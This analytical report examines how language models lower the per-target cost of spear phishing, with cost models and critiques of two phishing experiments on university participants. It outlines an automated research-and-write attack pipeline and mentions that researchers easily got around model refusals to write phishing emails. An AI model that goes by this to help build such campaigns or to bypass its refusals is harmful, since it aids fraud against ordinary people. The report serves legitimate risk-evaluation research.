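# Measuring how language models change the per-target cost of tailored attacks

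## How the cost of reaching one more victim shapes crime

A tailored attack is a fraud, an extortion attempt or a computer break-in that the attacker fits to one particular victim. In spear phishing, the most familiar kind, the attacker sends a deceptive email that mentions details such as the recipient's current project or a colleague's name, hoping that the recipient will follow a link, give up a password or pay a false invoice. In generic phishing, the attacker sends the same deceptive message to many people. Tailoring used to require a person to research each victim and write the message, and the expense kept it rare. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do both. The effect on crime depends on how a criminal's costs grow with the number of victims, which security researchers studied well before chatbots could write emails.

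### Scalable and targeted attacks

Close to two billion people used the Internet in 2010, and many of them neglected even basic precautions, yet only a small fraction seemed to come to harm in any year. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley looked for the explanation in the economics of attacks. A scalable attack, such as spam, costs almost the same however many people it reaches, while a targeted attack needs effort for each victim. If C(N) is the cost of attacking N people, C(2N) is far below 2 × C(N) for a scalable attack and equal to 2 × C(N) for a targeted one.

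For the same money, a mass attack can reach far more people than one that requires work on each victim. One well-documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. If it just broke even, it also cost about $2,800. For that amount, an attacker who puts one hour of minimum-wage work into each victim could attack 386 people, so the spammer reaches roughly 900,000 times as many (own calculation).

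An attacker's income is the number of people attacked, times the share who succumb, times the average value taken from each of them. To earn as much as a spammer on the same budget, a targeted attacker has to make up for reaching fewer people with a higher success rate, richer victims, or both. A higher success rate seems very unlikely to be enough on its own. Herley cites an experiment in which 16% of people fell for generic phishing and 72% for messages that used personal information. That is a 4.5-fold gain, but the targeted attacker reaches hundreds of thousands of times fewer people. Mass attacks do have tiny success rates (one pharmacy spam campaign succeeded with about one recipient in twelve million), so a skilled attacker has some room to do better than 4.5. But mass attackers also steal and sell so much that they drive down the price of what they steal, while the targeted attacker's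 cost per victim stays the same.

The targeted attacker's remaining option is to choose richer victims. If the spammer reaches 10,000 times as many people, and the targeted attacker's victims are each worth 1,000 times the average, the targeted attacker needs a success rate ten times higher to match the spammer's return. Herley concluded that targeted attackers need value that is high, concentrated in a few people and visible from outside. If everyone is worth the same, or the rich look like everyone else, the targeted attacker can do no better than pick at random. Wealth is concentrated in this way. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* reports that fewer than 2% of people in the United States have above-average wealth. This protects the rest, because time spent on them lowers the attacker's average return. Herley told the workshop where he presented the work that "most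 users never see most attacks," according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010).

Herley also calculated how cheap tailoring would have to be for a spammer to afford it. Given the 4.5-fold gain and the income of that spam campaign, the extra cost had to stay below $0.00002 per message, which in 2010 ruled out any human involvement. Language models have not made tailoring that cheap. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, paid about four cents in model fees for each tailored email, some 2,000 times too much for spam of that kind (own calculation). Tailoring at four cents makes sense for victims worth much more than the average spam recipient, but they can be far less rich than the people a criminal would once have spent an afternoon targeting.

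### A million dogs' names

Many people use a pet's name as a password, and a criminal who knows the name can get into their accounts. Yet this seldom ends in an emptied bank account. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) argue that this is because an attack can work on particular people and still lose money when the attacker tries it on a population.

Florêncio and Herley give an illustrative example in which 1% of users protect their bank account with their dog's name, a script can find the dog's name for 1% of users, and it can find the bank username for 1%. The attacker then gets into one account for every million people attacked. If the account holds $100, each attempt is worth a hundredth of a cent. The attack is also so simple that others will think of it. If a hundred criminals try it, they have to share the money from the same accounts, so each attempt is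 worth a ten-thousandth of a cent. Finding out each user's dog's name costs far more than that.

An attacker can't tell which people have bad passwords without paying for an attempt on each one. The gains from the few successes, minus the thefts that banks detect and reverse, therefore have to cover the cost of all the failures. Other people's caution protects careless users, because attackers can't make a living from a bad habit that too few people share.

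Some of this reasoning depends on what labor cost in 2011. Florêncio and Herley thought it was obviously impractical to search a thousand hijacked Facebook accounts for hints about the owners' bank usernames. A script could not do it well, and a person would cost too much. Language models can now do this work routinely, so this protection has weakened, but attackers still need to make a profit on average.

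### The arithmetic of one more target

An attacker's *fixed cost*, F, is what the attacker spends once, regardless of the number of victims, such as the cost of building a tool or developing a way to exploit a software flaw. Florêncio and Herley illustrate this with a criminal who might spam 350 million people for $100 but cannot reach 3.5 million for $1. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) reasoned in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* that if a new exploit is expensive to develop, mass attackers should keep using old ones for as long as those still work, and should prefer flaws that are easy to exploit. Two million attack signatures recorded by the security firm Symantec supported this. Earlier research they cite found that mass attackers on the web used about 100 of some 50,000 known flaws.

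The *per-target cost*, c, is the extra money and labor that one more victim takes. For a tailored email it is the writer's hourly wage times the hours spent, plus small charges such as model fees. Together the two make up the *cost curve*, the total cost as a function of the number of victims. In the simplest case it is a straight line:

C(N) = F + c × N

The total cost of an attack rises very little with each added target for spam, but steeply for attacks that need a person's attention. *Cost per success* is the per-target cost divided by the chance of a particular result, which must be named because getting a click costs the attacker much less than getting a payment.

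Whether to attack one more person then comes down to a comparison, which Heiding and colleagues use in their model of phishing profits. Let p be the click rate (the share of recipients who follow the link), q the conversion rate (the share of clicks that end in income for the attacker) and v the payoff when that happens. The attacker gains from one more target if

p × q × v > c

All three quantities on the left are averages over the group, because the attacker cannot know in advance who will fall for the message. Herley (2012) derived the same condition differently in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* He showed that if 1% of a population will yield anything, attacking all of it is profitable only when the net gain from a success is more than 99 times the cost of an attempt. In the rule above, if p × q is 1%, the payoff must exceed 100 times c, and subtracting the cost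 of the successful attempt gives Herley's 99. Expenses that arise only after someone responds, such as paying a "money mule" to pass on stolen funds, reduce v, and cheaper messages do not lower them.

Over N targets the profit is N × (pqv − c) − F. Setting it to zero gives the *break-even size*, the number of targets at which income covers the fixed cost:

N = F / (pqv − c)

If pqv is below c there is no such number. Every extra target adds to the loss.

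Suppose an attacker sends tailored emails to 20,000 office workers. Of the recipients, 20% click, and 2% of those clicks lead to a payment, which averages $500. Each target is therefore worth 0.20 × 0.02 × $500 = $2 on average. Tailoring the emails by hand costs $3 per target, while using a language model costs $0.10 per target plus $9,500 up front for a tool to run it.

| | Tailoring by hand | Tailoring by model |
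|---|---|---|
| Per-target cost | $3.00 | $0.10 |
| Expected income per target | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Profit or loss per target | −$1.00 | +$1.90 |
| Cost per click | $15 | $0.50 |
| Cost per payment | $750 | $25 |
| Fixed cost | $0 | $9,500 |
| Break-even size | none | 5,000 |

An attacker who writes the emails by hand would spend $750 to obtain each $500 payment, and so leaves these people alone. With the model, the attacker breaks even at 5,000 targets and earns $28,500 from the whole group. The model's emails are no more convincing than the handwritten ones, and they would still cover their own per-target cost if their click rate fell from 20% to just above 1%. A human writer would need a click rate above 30% to make the group worth attacking.

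The lower cost also loosens Herley's requirement that value be visible. In a later article, *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley considers an attacker who needs one attempt in 20 to succeed, in a population where one person in 10,000 is a profitable victim. That attacker needs an outward sign that is 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. Herley compares this with mammography, where, after decades of work, a positive result is about 14.5 times as common in women with cancer as in women without. If the cost of an attempt falls thirtyfold, as in the invented example, and the payoff stays the same, one success in 600 is enough, and the sign need only be about 17 times as common (own calculation). Such a sign is still hard to find, but the ratio is close to mammography's.

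The table may overstate what criminals gain from tailoring. Even if a tailored attack is profitable, a criminal will choose it over a generic message only if the extra income exceeds the extra cost. The values of p, q and v will also change. Once tailored attacks become cheap, Herley's argument about commodities applies to them too, as more criminals compete for the same accounts and banks and employers learn to recognize the approach. Heiding and colleagues similarly warn that their own profit estimates may hold only until people and companies adapt. The $1.90 margin is therefore best read as what the first attackers earn.

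### What tests of AI models measure

In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) write that criminals have generally had to choose between putting much effort into one valuable target, such as a bank, and using the same crude attack on millions. They argue that language models could let attackers put that much effort into each of many targets. They did not think that the models of early 2025 could match expert humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, or would much help a well-funded group rob a single institution. Their view of the models' skill is now out of date, but their argument requires only adequate work at a low price. Reliability also matters less to a thief than to most users of software. Carlini and colleagues note that if a tenth of the attempts fail because the model imagined a flaw, the attacker loses a tenth of the value. *Frontier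 AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) makes a related but more general argument that when each unit of spending buys a larger chance of success, attackers can go after systems that were previously too costly to break into.

Many safety tests measure a model's *peak capability*, the hardest task it can do, whatever the cost and however rarely it succeeds. A tester might set a difficult hacking exercise, allow many attempts and record whether any of them succeeds. Most of the experts whose advice appears in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which covers how to report tests for chemical and biological risks, thought that human participants in "maximal capability evaluations" should be trained on AI tools or already know them, and that finding a model's best performance may require a version with its safeguards removed. This approach is sensible if the worry is a single catastrophic success,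 because someone who needs only one weapon cares little what a second would cost. Fraud involves many targets, and passing the hardest exercise does not show whether an attacker could afford to repeat it 20,000 times.

*Uplift* is how much better, faster or cheaper people do a task with a model than with the tools they had before. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend measuring it by comparing people who have only conventional tools such as web search, the model working alone, and people working with the model. Their main measure is the performance of people with the model divided by the performance of people without it. They argue, with some justification, that red-teamers (people who deliberately try to draw harmful output from a model) usually stop once the harmful text appears and seldom check what they could have done with a search engine.

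*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls "uplift" poorly defined and hard to measure, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a primary term, partly because it leaves open what a study is estimating. In the example of the invented office workers, the uplift ratio depends on what is measured. Measured by click rate, it is 20% divided by 20%, or 1.0, which means no enhancement on Vaccaro and colleagues' scale. Measured by targets reached per dollar of per-target cost, it is 30. Vaccaro and colleagues' ratio can accommodate either, since they allow speed as well as quality as the underlying measure. An uplift study can therefore capture the fall in cost if its designers count time and money. If they score only the quality of the best email, they will correctly find that the model is no better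 than a skilled human, but they will miss that 20,000 more people have become worth attacking.

Should misuse tests for crimes that make money through volume measure the cost of reaching one more victim instead of a model's best performance? How should that cost factor into risk thresholds, the stated levels of capability or expected harm at which a developer must add safeguards or hold back a model? The answers depend on how much language models have lowered c and how p, q and v change when they do.

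## The 101-person spear-phishing experiment and its profit model

In *Spear Phishing with Large Language Models*, Hazell (2023) used OpenAI's models to write a tailored email to each of more than 600 British Members of Parliament. Each email cost about a cent to generate, and Hazell sent none of them. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023) sent phishing emails to 112 people. The emails written by GPT-4 had a click rate of 30–44%, compared with 69–79% for emails that humans wrote using a set of rules for deceptive messages.

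A year later, Heiding and mostly the same colleagues automated the whole attack, from researching the victim to sending the email. They tested it on 101 people and used the results to model a phisher's profits. Their 2024 preprint is the source of the four-cent email mentioned earlier and of the claim that AI can make phishing up to 50 times as profitable. The experiment is good evidence that tailoring has become cheap, but the profit model is much weaker, mainly because of how it counts human labor.

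### Four groups of about 25 people

The team recruited participants with flyers around university campuses and messages to university mailing lists, offering $5 as a gift card or donation. Volunteers stated their affiliation and field and expected to receive marketing emails. They learned only afterward that the study was about phishing and had tracked their clicks. A university ethics board had approved the deception, and every link led to a harmless survey.

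The study randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages, and the intervals show the range of true click rates consistent with each result (own calculations).

| Group | Email | Clicked | Click rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Generic invitation to a paid research workshop, adapted from spam | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4–29% |
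| Human expert | One invitation to join research projects, the same for everyone | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
| Fully automated | A different email for each person | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35–71% |
| Automated, with human checking | A different email for each person, edited where the researchers saw a need | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37–73% |

For the two automated groups, OpenAI's GPT-4o searched the web for each participant, usually stopping after two to five sources, and compiled a profile. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote an email that might mention the person's latest project or collaborators. The researchers judged 88% of the profiles accurate and useful, while 4% described the wrong person. The participants made the search easier by stating where they worked or studied, so a criminal with only a list of names would probably do worse.

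These are click rates for delivered emails. Spam filters blocked several of the generic messages during pilot tests, and the team dropped those from the study. A real spammer's click rate per message sent would therefore be lower than 12%, and the researchers had expected less than 5%.

Even with such small groups, the gap between 12% and 54% is too large to be explained by chance. Credible emails that fit their readers drew many more clicks than generic phishing. The model and the human experts had almost identical click rates, but the experiment can't show that they are equally good, because with groups this small the true difference could be as much as 28 percentage points in either direction (own calculation). In a later trial with 7,741 university employees, human-written emails beat the model's.

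A formatting mistake also makes the comparison less reliable. In 11 of the 24 human-expert emails, the link extended past the intended words to the end of the message. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 (38%, own calculation) who got the email as planned. With so few people, the difference may be due to chance, but if the mistake did attract clicks, the human-expert emails were less persuasive than their 54% click rate suggests.

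Only 60 of the 101 participants were active, meaning they clicked or claimed the gift card within a week. Heiding and colleagues suggest that some of the others seldom read their email, so the true click rates may be higher. That is plausible, but a click rate for active participants alone would be too high, because everyone who clicked counts as active.

### The labor in one tailored email

To find out how long the tool's work would take by hand, two of the researchers did it themselves for four targets, aiming to collect as much information as the tool did. They averaged 23 minutes and 27 seconds of research and 10 minutes and 10 seconds of writing per target, about 34 minutes in all. When the tool did the work and a person checked it, the human time fell to 2 minutes and 41 seconds, a saving of 92%. The fully automated version took no human time and cost only the four cents in model fees.

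At $5.47 an hour, the lower of the two wages in the preprint, each target costs about $3.06 by hand, $0.28 using the model with checking, and $0.04 without checking (own calculation). The researchers timed themselves, and on only four targets. But even if a practiced criminal needed only ten minutes per target, the labor would still cost more than 20 times as much as using the model without checking.

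Human checking seems to have added little. The researchers corrected 8% of the profiles and changed the text of 48% of the emails, but three-quarters of those changes involved only one or a few words. Reviewing an email that needed no changes still took about a minute. The companies' safeguards didn't raise the cost much. The models never refused to research a target, and the researchers easily got around their refusals to write the emails.

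### The profit model, term by term

The preprint fills in the terms of the rule p × q × v > c as follows:

- The click rate, p, is 53.8%, from the fully automated group.
- The conversion rate, q, is 7.9%, 2.35% or 0.6%. The experiment ended at the click, so the team borrowed figures from online marketing: the best industry (food and beverages), the median, and the worst (real estate).
- The payoff, v, is $136 per successful attack, an industry estimate.
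- The per-target cost, c, is one minute of the attacker's time plus $0.05, of which four cents pay for the model and one for sending the email. The minute costs either the average American wage of $34.55 an hour or the average Russian wage of $5.47, which the team chose because more spam comes from Russia than from any other country. At the Russian wage, c is about $0.14.
- The fixed cost, F, is $16,120: 260 hours to build the tool, at a machine-learning engineer's average pay of $62 an hour.

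The minute is an odd entry, since the same preprint describes the fully automated process as needing no human time.

For the median conversion rate and the Russian wage, the break-even size is:

N = 16,120 / (0.538 × 0.0235 × 136 − 5.47/60 − 0.05) ≈ 10,213

The same sum reproduces all three of the published results:

| Conversion rate | Expected income per target | Profit per target | Break-even size |
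|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9% | $5.78 | $5.64 | 2,859 |
| 2.35% | $1.72 | $1.58 | 10,213 |
| 0.6% | $0.44 | $0.30 | 54,123 |

The break-even size is 19 times as large at the lowest conversion rate as at the highest. The price of an email matters much less, at least when conversion is high. If each email were free, the break-even size of 2,859 would fall only to 2,789 (own calculation).

Profit depends heavily on the click rate, which was measured among students and researchers who had signed up to receive emails. If 10% of targets clicked, the attacker would need about 90,000 targets to break even in the median case and would lose money on every target at the lowest conversion rate (own calculation).

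Automation looks worse than it should because the model assumes the attacker earns a Russian wage of $5.47 an hour while running the tool but pays $62 an hour to have it built. At $5.47 an hour, the 260 hours of building would cost about $1,400, and the three break-even sizes would drop to roughly 250, 900 and 4,800 (own calculation).

### One email, counted 24 times

The profit model assumes that the human expert spends 30 minutes on each target. At the Russian wage, that time plus a cent for sending costs about $2.75 per target, so expert phishing loses money at both the lowest and median conversion rates. In the experiment, however, the researchers wrote one email for the whole human group, an invitation to "interdisciplinary" research projects that was broad enough to interest students in any field.

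Half an hour of work spread over 25 targets is 72 seconds each, or about $0.12 per target. That is slightly less than the $0.14 for an automated email, and there is no tool to build (own calculation). Automation therefore has no cost advantage at the scale of the experiment. Without the questionable minute, an automated email would cost $0.05, but at a saving of $0.07 per target, it would take about 230,000 targets to recover the cost of the tool.

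The generic email has the same problem, because the profit model assumes 15 minutes of work for every recipient, as if a spammer wrote each copy from scratch. As a result, generic phishing never makes a profit in the preprint. In their 2023 study, Heiding and colleagues instead spread 15 minutes over all 112 recipients and treated the cost of reaching more people as negligible, as it is for spam.

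If the only cost of a generic email is the cent it takes to send, it is profitable at all three conversion rates, even with a 12% click rate. For an attacker choosing between generic and tailored emails, building the tool is worthwhile only if tailoring earns enough extra to cover the tool's cost. That takes about 3,700, 13,200 or 75,300 targets, depending on the conversion rate, instead of 2,859, 10,213 or 54,123 (own calculation). Generic phishing probably has a lower click rate outside the experiment, which would bring the higher numbers back down.

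Heiding and colleagues reply that the shared email worked because everyone in the group belonged to a university. They expect that it would fail in a company or a mixed population, and that writing a version for each kind of reader would take a lot of work. This is a fair point about large campaigns and the best argument for automation. But it doesn't justify the profit model's numbers, which combine the click rate of a shared email with roughly the labor of an individual one. Nobody in the experiment received an email that a person had researched and written for them alone, so the click rate for such emails is unknown.

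Automation therefore saves the most per target when targets have little in common, because each human-written email then suits fewer people. With the preprint's figures, an email that takes a person half an hour to write costs less per target than an automated one if it suits at least 21 people, who might be members of a university department or customers of a small bank. If each email suits only five people, the human cost is about $0.56 per target, and the tool pays for itself after about 39,000 targets. If every target needs a separate email, the tool pays for itself after about 6,200 (own calculations).

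### From a click to money

No one in the experiment lost money or gave up a password, so the conversion rate is a guess based on marketing data. Those data show how often visitors to a shop's website buy something, whereas a phisher has to get a password or payment out of the victim and then get the money past the bank. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, the journal version published in 2026, acknowledges that the true rate could be higher, because people who fall for the email may be easy to deceive again, or lower, because some will notice the fraud after clicking.

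Both versions also leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money, which they note probably makes their profit estimates too high. The omission matters most when few clicks convert. At the 0.6% rate, the automated attacker earns $0.30 per target, or $0.55 per click, enough to pay for six minutes of work at the Russian wage. If following up on a click takes longer on average, the attack loses money at any scale. At the median rate, the earnings cover 32 minutes per click (own calculations). A language model could perhaps do this work too, but the experiment didn't test that.

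Better filters would reduce p. When asked how suspicious an email was, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged about 97% of 363 phishing emails, including all 51 that the tool had written for the experiment. If a filter stopped 97% of an attacker's emails, the expected income per target at the median conversion rate would fall from $1.72 to about five cents, less than the cost of sending the email (own calculation). Claude flagged none of the 18 legitimate emails in the test, but 18 are too few to show how often such a filter would block ordinary mail.

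### What changed in the journal version

The 2026 version reports the same 101 people, the same click rates and the same language models, which are now more than two years old. The main change to the profit model is the wage, which Heiding and colleagues lowered from the Russian figure of $5.47 to a global average of $2.25. This reduces the break-even sizes to 2,832, 9,878 and 45,860, though the discussion section still gives the old figure of 2,859.

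Cheaper labor helps expert phishing more than AI phishing, because expert phishing uses more of it. At $2.25 an hour, expert phishing makes a small profit at the median conversion rate, even at the full 30 minutes per target. Both versions state that for groups of around 5,000 people, AI phishing is more profitable than expert phishing at every conversion rate. Using the preprint's numbers, however, AI phishing becomes more profitable only at about 6,200 targets, and using the journal's, only at between 15,400 and 16,000 (own calculation).

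The journal version keeps the 30 minutes per target and the marketing conversion rates, explains where each number comes from, and adds a test of the fixed cost. Doubling that cost to $32,240 raises the smallest break-even size from about 2,800 targets to 5,600. Heiding and colleagues call this increase modest, but the break-even size doubles with the fixed cost because the profit per target stays the same.

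The most useful addition is an estimate of the cost of defense. Screening 1,000 emails with a 2025 model costs between $3 and $9. At the lowest conversion rate, screening is worth the cost if phishing makes up at least 0.69% to 2.56% of all email, depending on the model. The team cites an estimate that the share is about 1%.

### The spread of "up to 50 times"

The abstracts of both versions state that AI raises the profitability of phishing by up to 50 times, for "larger audiences" in the preprint and "large-scale campaigns" in the journal. Neither version shows how the team calculated this figure. The closest match in the preprint comes from comparing profit per hour of the attacker's time. At the Russian wage and the highest conversion rate, automated phishing earns $338.60 an hour and expert phishing $6.10, a ratio of about 55. With the journal's lower wage the ratio is 36, and at the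 median conversion rate it is 82, because the expert's profit is close to zero (own calculations).

Most of the 55-fold difference in hourly profit comes from the assumed working times. The automated attacker handles 60 targets an hour and the expert two, a factor of 30, while profit per target differs only by a factor of 1.8. If the expert's half hour covers 25 people, as it did in the experiment, the ratio of hourly profits falls from 55 to about 1.2 (own calculations).

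The hourly figures also exclude the cost of building the tool, so they don't show the total profit from a large campaign. The Debrief, a news site, reported that the 50-fold gain applied to groups of around 10,000 people. For a group of that size and the highest conversion rate, the preprint's numbers give a total profit of about $40,300 with automation and $30,800 without, or 1.3 times as much. With the wage used in the journal version, the human expert makes more, at $46,900 against $40,800 with automation (own calculations). Profit per hour still matters to a criminal who works alone, since writing to 10,000 people at half an hour each would take 5,000 hours.

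The team repeated the claim in an online summary, *Human study on AI spear phishing campaigns*. One reader there wondered why scammers did not already seem to be making full use of the method, and the researchers answered that it was "just a matter of time."

The number reached a far larger audience through Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2025). According to PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often*, Microsoft wrote that automation "has the potential to increase phishing profitability by up to 50 times" and gave click rates of 54% for AI-automated emails and 12% for "standard attempts." All three figures match those of the 101-person experiment, where 54% was 14 people and 12% was three.

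News coverage made little of this clear. PC Gamer said most of the report's data came from Microsoft's fiscal year, July 2024 to June 2025, which makes the click rates look like measurements of real attacks on Microsoft's customers. SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* presented the figures as the Microsoft report's findings. A Microsoft summary lists the 54% click rate as a 4.5-fold increase, while a Microsoft web page about the same report describes AI-driven phishing as three times more effective than traditional campaigns.

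## The university field experiment with 7,741 employees

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent phishing emails to 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. These included 100 emails that a researcher wrote by hand after gathering information about each recipient, a type of email that the earlier 101-person experiment did not test.

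The paper reports that automated personalization almost triples the click rate and costs about $0.03 per email. The cost figure is credible but covers only running costs. The increase in clicks is partly due to differences between the employees who received each type of email. Among comparable employees, personalization probably raised the click rate by a factor closer to 1.5 to 2. Handwritten emails drew more than twice as many clicks as the automated ones, so an attacker with few targets can still earn more by paying a person to write them.

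### Small models on one graphics card

The attack starts from an email address and has three stages. First, a program looks up the address in a search engine and downloads the top five pages, and a language model extracts whatever concerns the target. A second model then condenses the extracts into a profile. Finally, a model picks a suitable sender from a list of invented people and writes an email that fits the profile. Most of the emails were about university life, such as conference invitations, collaboration requests and seminar announcements.

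Czybik and colleagues assumed an attacker who avoids commercial chatbots for secrecy, so they used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing how they are used. The models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which was small even in 2025, and they ran on a single graphics card that rents for about $2 an hour.

The team had to balance quality against processing time when choosing models, as a criminal would. To extract information about 100 people, one 14-billion-parameter model needed 2 hours and 15 minutes, while a 3-billion-parameter model took 18 minutes. This stage processes five pages per person, and the larger models were only marginally better at it, so the team used the small model there and the larger ones for the profile and the email. In a side trial with a few consenting people, ChatGPT produced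 better profiles than the local models did. An attacker less concerned with secrecy could probably have done better, and today's models are stronger.

### Who received which email

The search found public information for 4,010 of the 7,741 addresses. The other 3,731 employees could not receive a tailored email, so the team sent each one of two generic emails. From the 4,010, the team randomly chose 100 to receive handwritten emails and divided the rest by profile length into three groups of about 1,300. It then randomly picked 200 from each group to receive generic emails as a control, which left 3,310 for automated spear phishing.

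A senior researcher with phishing expertise wrote the 100 handwritten emails. For each target, the researcher spent five minutes searching five websites and two minutes writing. One of the two generic emails was a password-reset notice for the university's file-sharing service, modeled on earlier phishing exercises there. The other, written by GPT-4o, invited recipients to take a survey about communication within the university.

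The trial was part of the university's mandatory security training, so nobody could opt out. A week before the first phishing emails, every employee received a message announcing the exercise, with links to training material and instructions to delete anything suspicious. This warning probably lowered click rates.

The university also whitelisted the sending server in its spam filter so that no email would be blocked. The whitelisting may have made little difference, because the university's commercial filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when exposed to the attack. However, the campaign reused its sender names, and Czybik and colleagues note that a filter could have used those names to block the emails once someone noticed the pattern.

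| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Share of sent | Share of delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated spear phishing | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% | 10.4% |
| Handwritten spear phishing | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by GPT-4o | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| Generic password reset | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 3.6% | 4.1% |

### Nearly triple, or nearly double

The published 10.0% click rate for automated spear phishing is a share of emails sent, while the other three published rates are shares of emails delivered. The click rate for automated spear phishing was 2.6 times that of the two generic emails combined if both rates are calculated from emails delivered, and 3.0 times if both are calculated from emails sent (own calculations).

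Czybik and colleagues give the ratio as 2.74. Combining the handwritten and automated emails gives the same figure, with 354 clicks on 3,276 delivered emails, against 144 on 3,653 for generic phishing (own calculation). *AI Goes Phishing*, an announcement from BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where some of the team work, has "three times as effective" above the text and 2.4 times within it.

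A more serious problem is that 85% of the delivered generic emails went to people with no public information about them, while every tailored email went to someone with some. People without public information clicked on 3.6% of the generic emails delivered to them, compared with 5.9% for people with public information. Some people without public information may rarely use their university accounts. About 17% of the generic emails sent to them never arrived, compared with 9% for people with public information (own calculations).

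The 600 randomly chosen controls allow a fairer comparison because they came from the same three groups as the people who received automated spear phishing. The table combines the results for the two generic emails and shows clicks per delivered email. The combined figures and ratios are this report's calculations.

| Length of profile | Automated spear phishing | Generic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
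| Short | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 2.3 |
| Medium | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) | 1.8 |
| Long | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 1.2 |
| All | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 32 of 547 (5.9%) | 1.8 |

Among people with public information, personalization raised the click rate about 1.8-fold. The controls clicked only 32 times, so the true ratio could plausibly be from 1.2 to 2.5. Tailored emails had 2.1 times the click rate of the password reset but only 1.5 times that of GPT-4o's survey invitation. If tailored emails and the survey invitation were equally effective, a gap that large between them would occur by chance about 6% of the time (own calculations).

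Even this comparison depends on which generic emails the team used. The employees had seen password-reset scams in earlier training. Two such exercises in 2024 had click rates of 5.3% and 7.0%, and the tailored emails' click rate was 2.0 and 1.5 times as high (own calculation). The tailored emails also differed in subject from the generic ones, as most offered something of academic interest. Nobody in Braunschweig received a shared invitation like the one that matched the tailored emails in the 101-person experiment, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from personal details rather than a more appealing subject.

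BIFOLD argues that the true effect is probably larger, because the models were simple and the employees were trained and forewarned. Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment in which unwarned people clicked more often. This is a good reason to expect higher click rates elsewhere, but not necessarily a higher ratio of tailored to generic clicks. If training mainly teaches people to recognize password-reset scams, it lowers clicks on generic emails more than on tailored ones, and the ratio would be smaller among untrained people.

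### Why the longest profiles drew the fewest clicks

In Braunschweig, the people with the longest profiles clicked on tailored emails about half as often as everyone else, though an attacker might expect to do best against people with a lot of public information. Tailoring added almost nothing to their click rate. They don't seem to have been much more careful in general, since they clicked on the generic emails about as often as people with short profiles did.

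Czybik and colleagues looked for the reason in how the models handled the source material. When there was little of it, the profile-writing model reused its words, and the resulting email stuck to a few known facts. With more material, the model paraphrased, changed the emphasis and sometimes speculated. On a scale where 1 means identical use of words, the similarity between source text and profile was about 0.4 for short profiles, 0.28 for medium ones and 0.2 for long ones. Emails based on long profiles also strayed furthest from their subject matter, with 70% sharing few or no key terms with the profile, compared with 65% for short profiles and 62% for medium ones.

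The explanation is plausible but fits the click rates only loosely. Similarity fell most between short and medium profiles, where the click rate barely changed. A difference of five to eight percentage points in shared key terms also seems too small to halve the click rate. Another possibility is that many people with long profiles are established academics who get more conference invitations than they can read, but the trial did not test this.

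Whatever the cause, collecting more about each person did not make the attacks more profitable. Extracting information from webpages took 15 of the roughly 50 hours of computing, more than any other step, and the people with the most extracted text were the least profitable targets. An attacker using models like these could save money by reading fewer pages, though a better model might make good use of a long profile.

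### The price of a click

Running all the stages for 4,010 people took about 50 hours, or 45 seconds per person. At $2 an hour, the graphics card accounts for about $100, and search queries cost another $20, so each email cost about $0.03. (The paper's introduction mentions a budget of $150 for 3,310 people, which would be 4.5 cents each.)

Writing an email by hand took seven minutes, about a fifth of the 34 minutes in the 101-person experiment. That time costs $0.64 at the Russian wage of $5.47 an hour and $4.03 at the American wage of $34.55, both from that experiment's profit model.

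The table uses clicks per email sent, because an attacker pays for an email whether or not it arrives. It shows the cost per click, and the attacker's profit per target at three hypothetical values for a click (own calculations).

| | Automated | By hand at $5.47 an hour | By hand at $34.55 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per email | $0.03 | $0.64 | $4.03 |
| Clicks per 100 emails | 10 | 24 | 24 |
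| Cost per click | $0.30 | $2.66 | $16.80 |
| Profit per target if a click is worth $1 | $0.07 | −$0.40 | −$3.79 |
| Profit per target if a click is worth $5 | $0.47 | $0.56 | −$2.83 |
| Profit per target if a click is worth $50 | $4.95 | $11.36 | $7.97 |

An attacker with more potential victims than money should automate, because automated emails produce about nine times as many clicks per dollar as emails written manually at the lower wage. An attacker with a limited list of victims might pay more per click to get more clicks from the list. Writing to all 3,310 people manually would take 386 hours and cost about $2,110 at the lower wage, compared with $99 for the automated emails. At the click rates in the trial, the manual emails would produce about 794 clicks instead of 330. The additional 464 clicks would cost about $4.30 each, or $28.50 each at the higher wage (own calculations).

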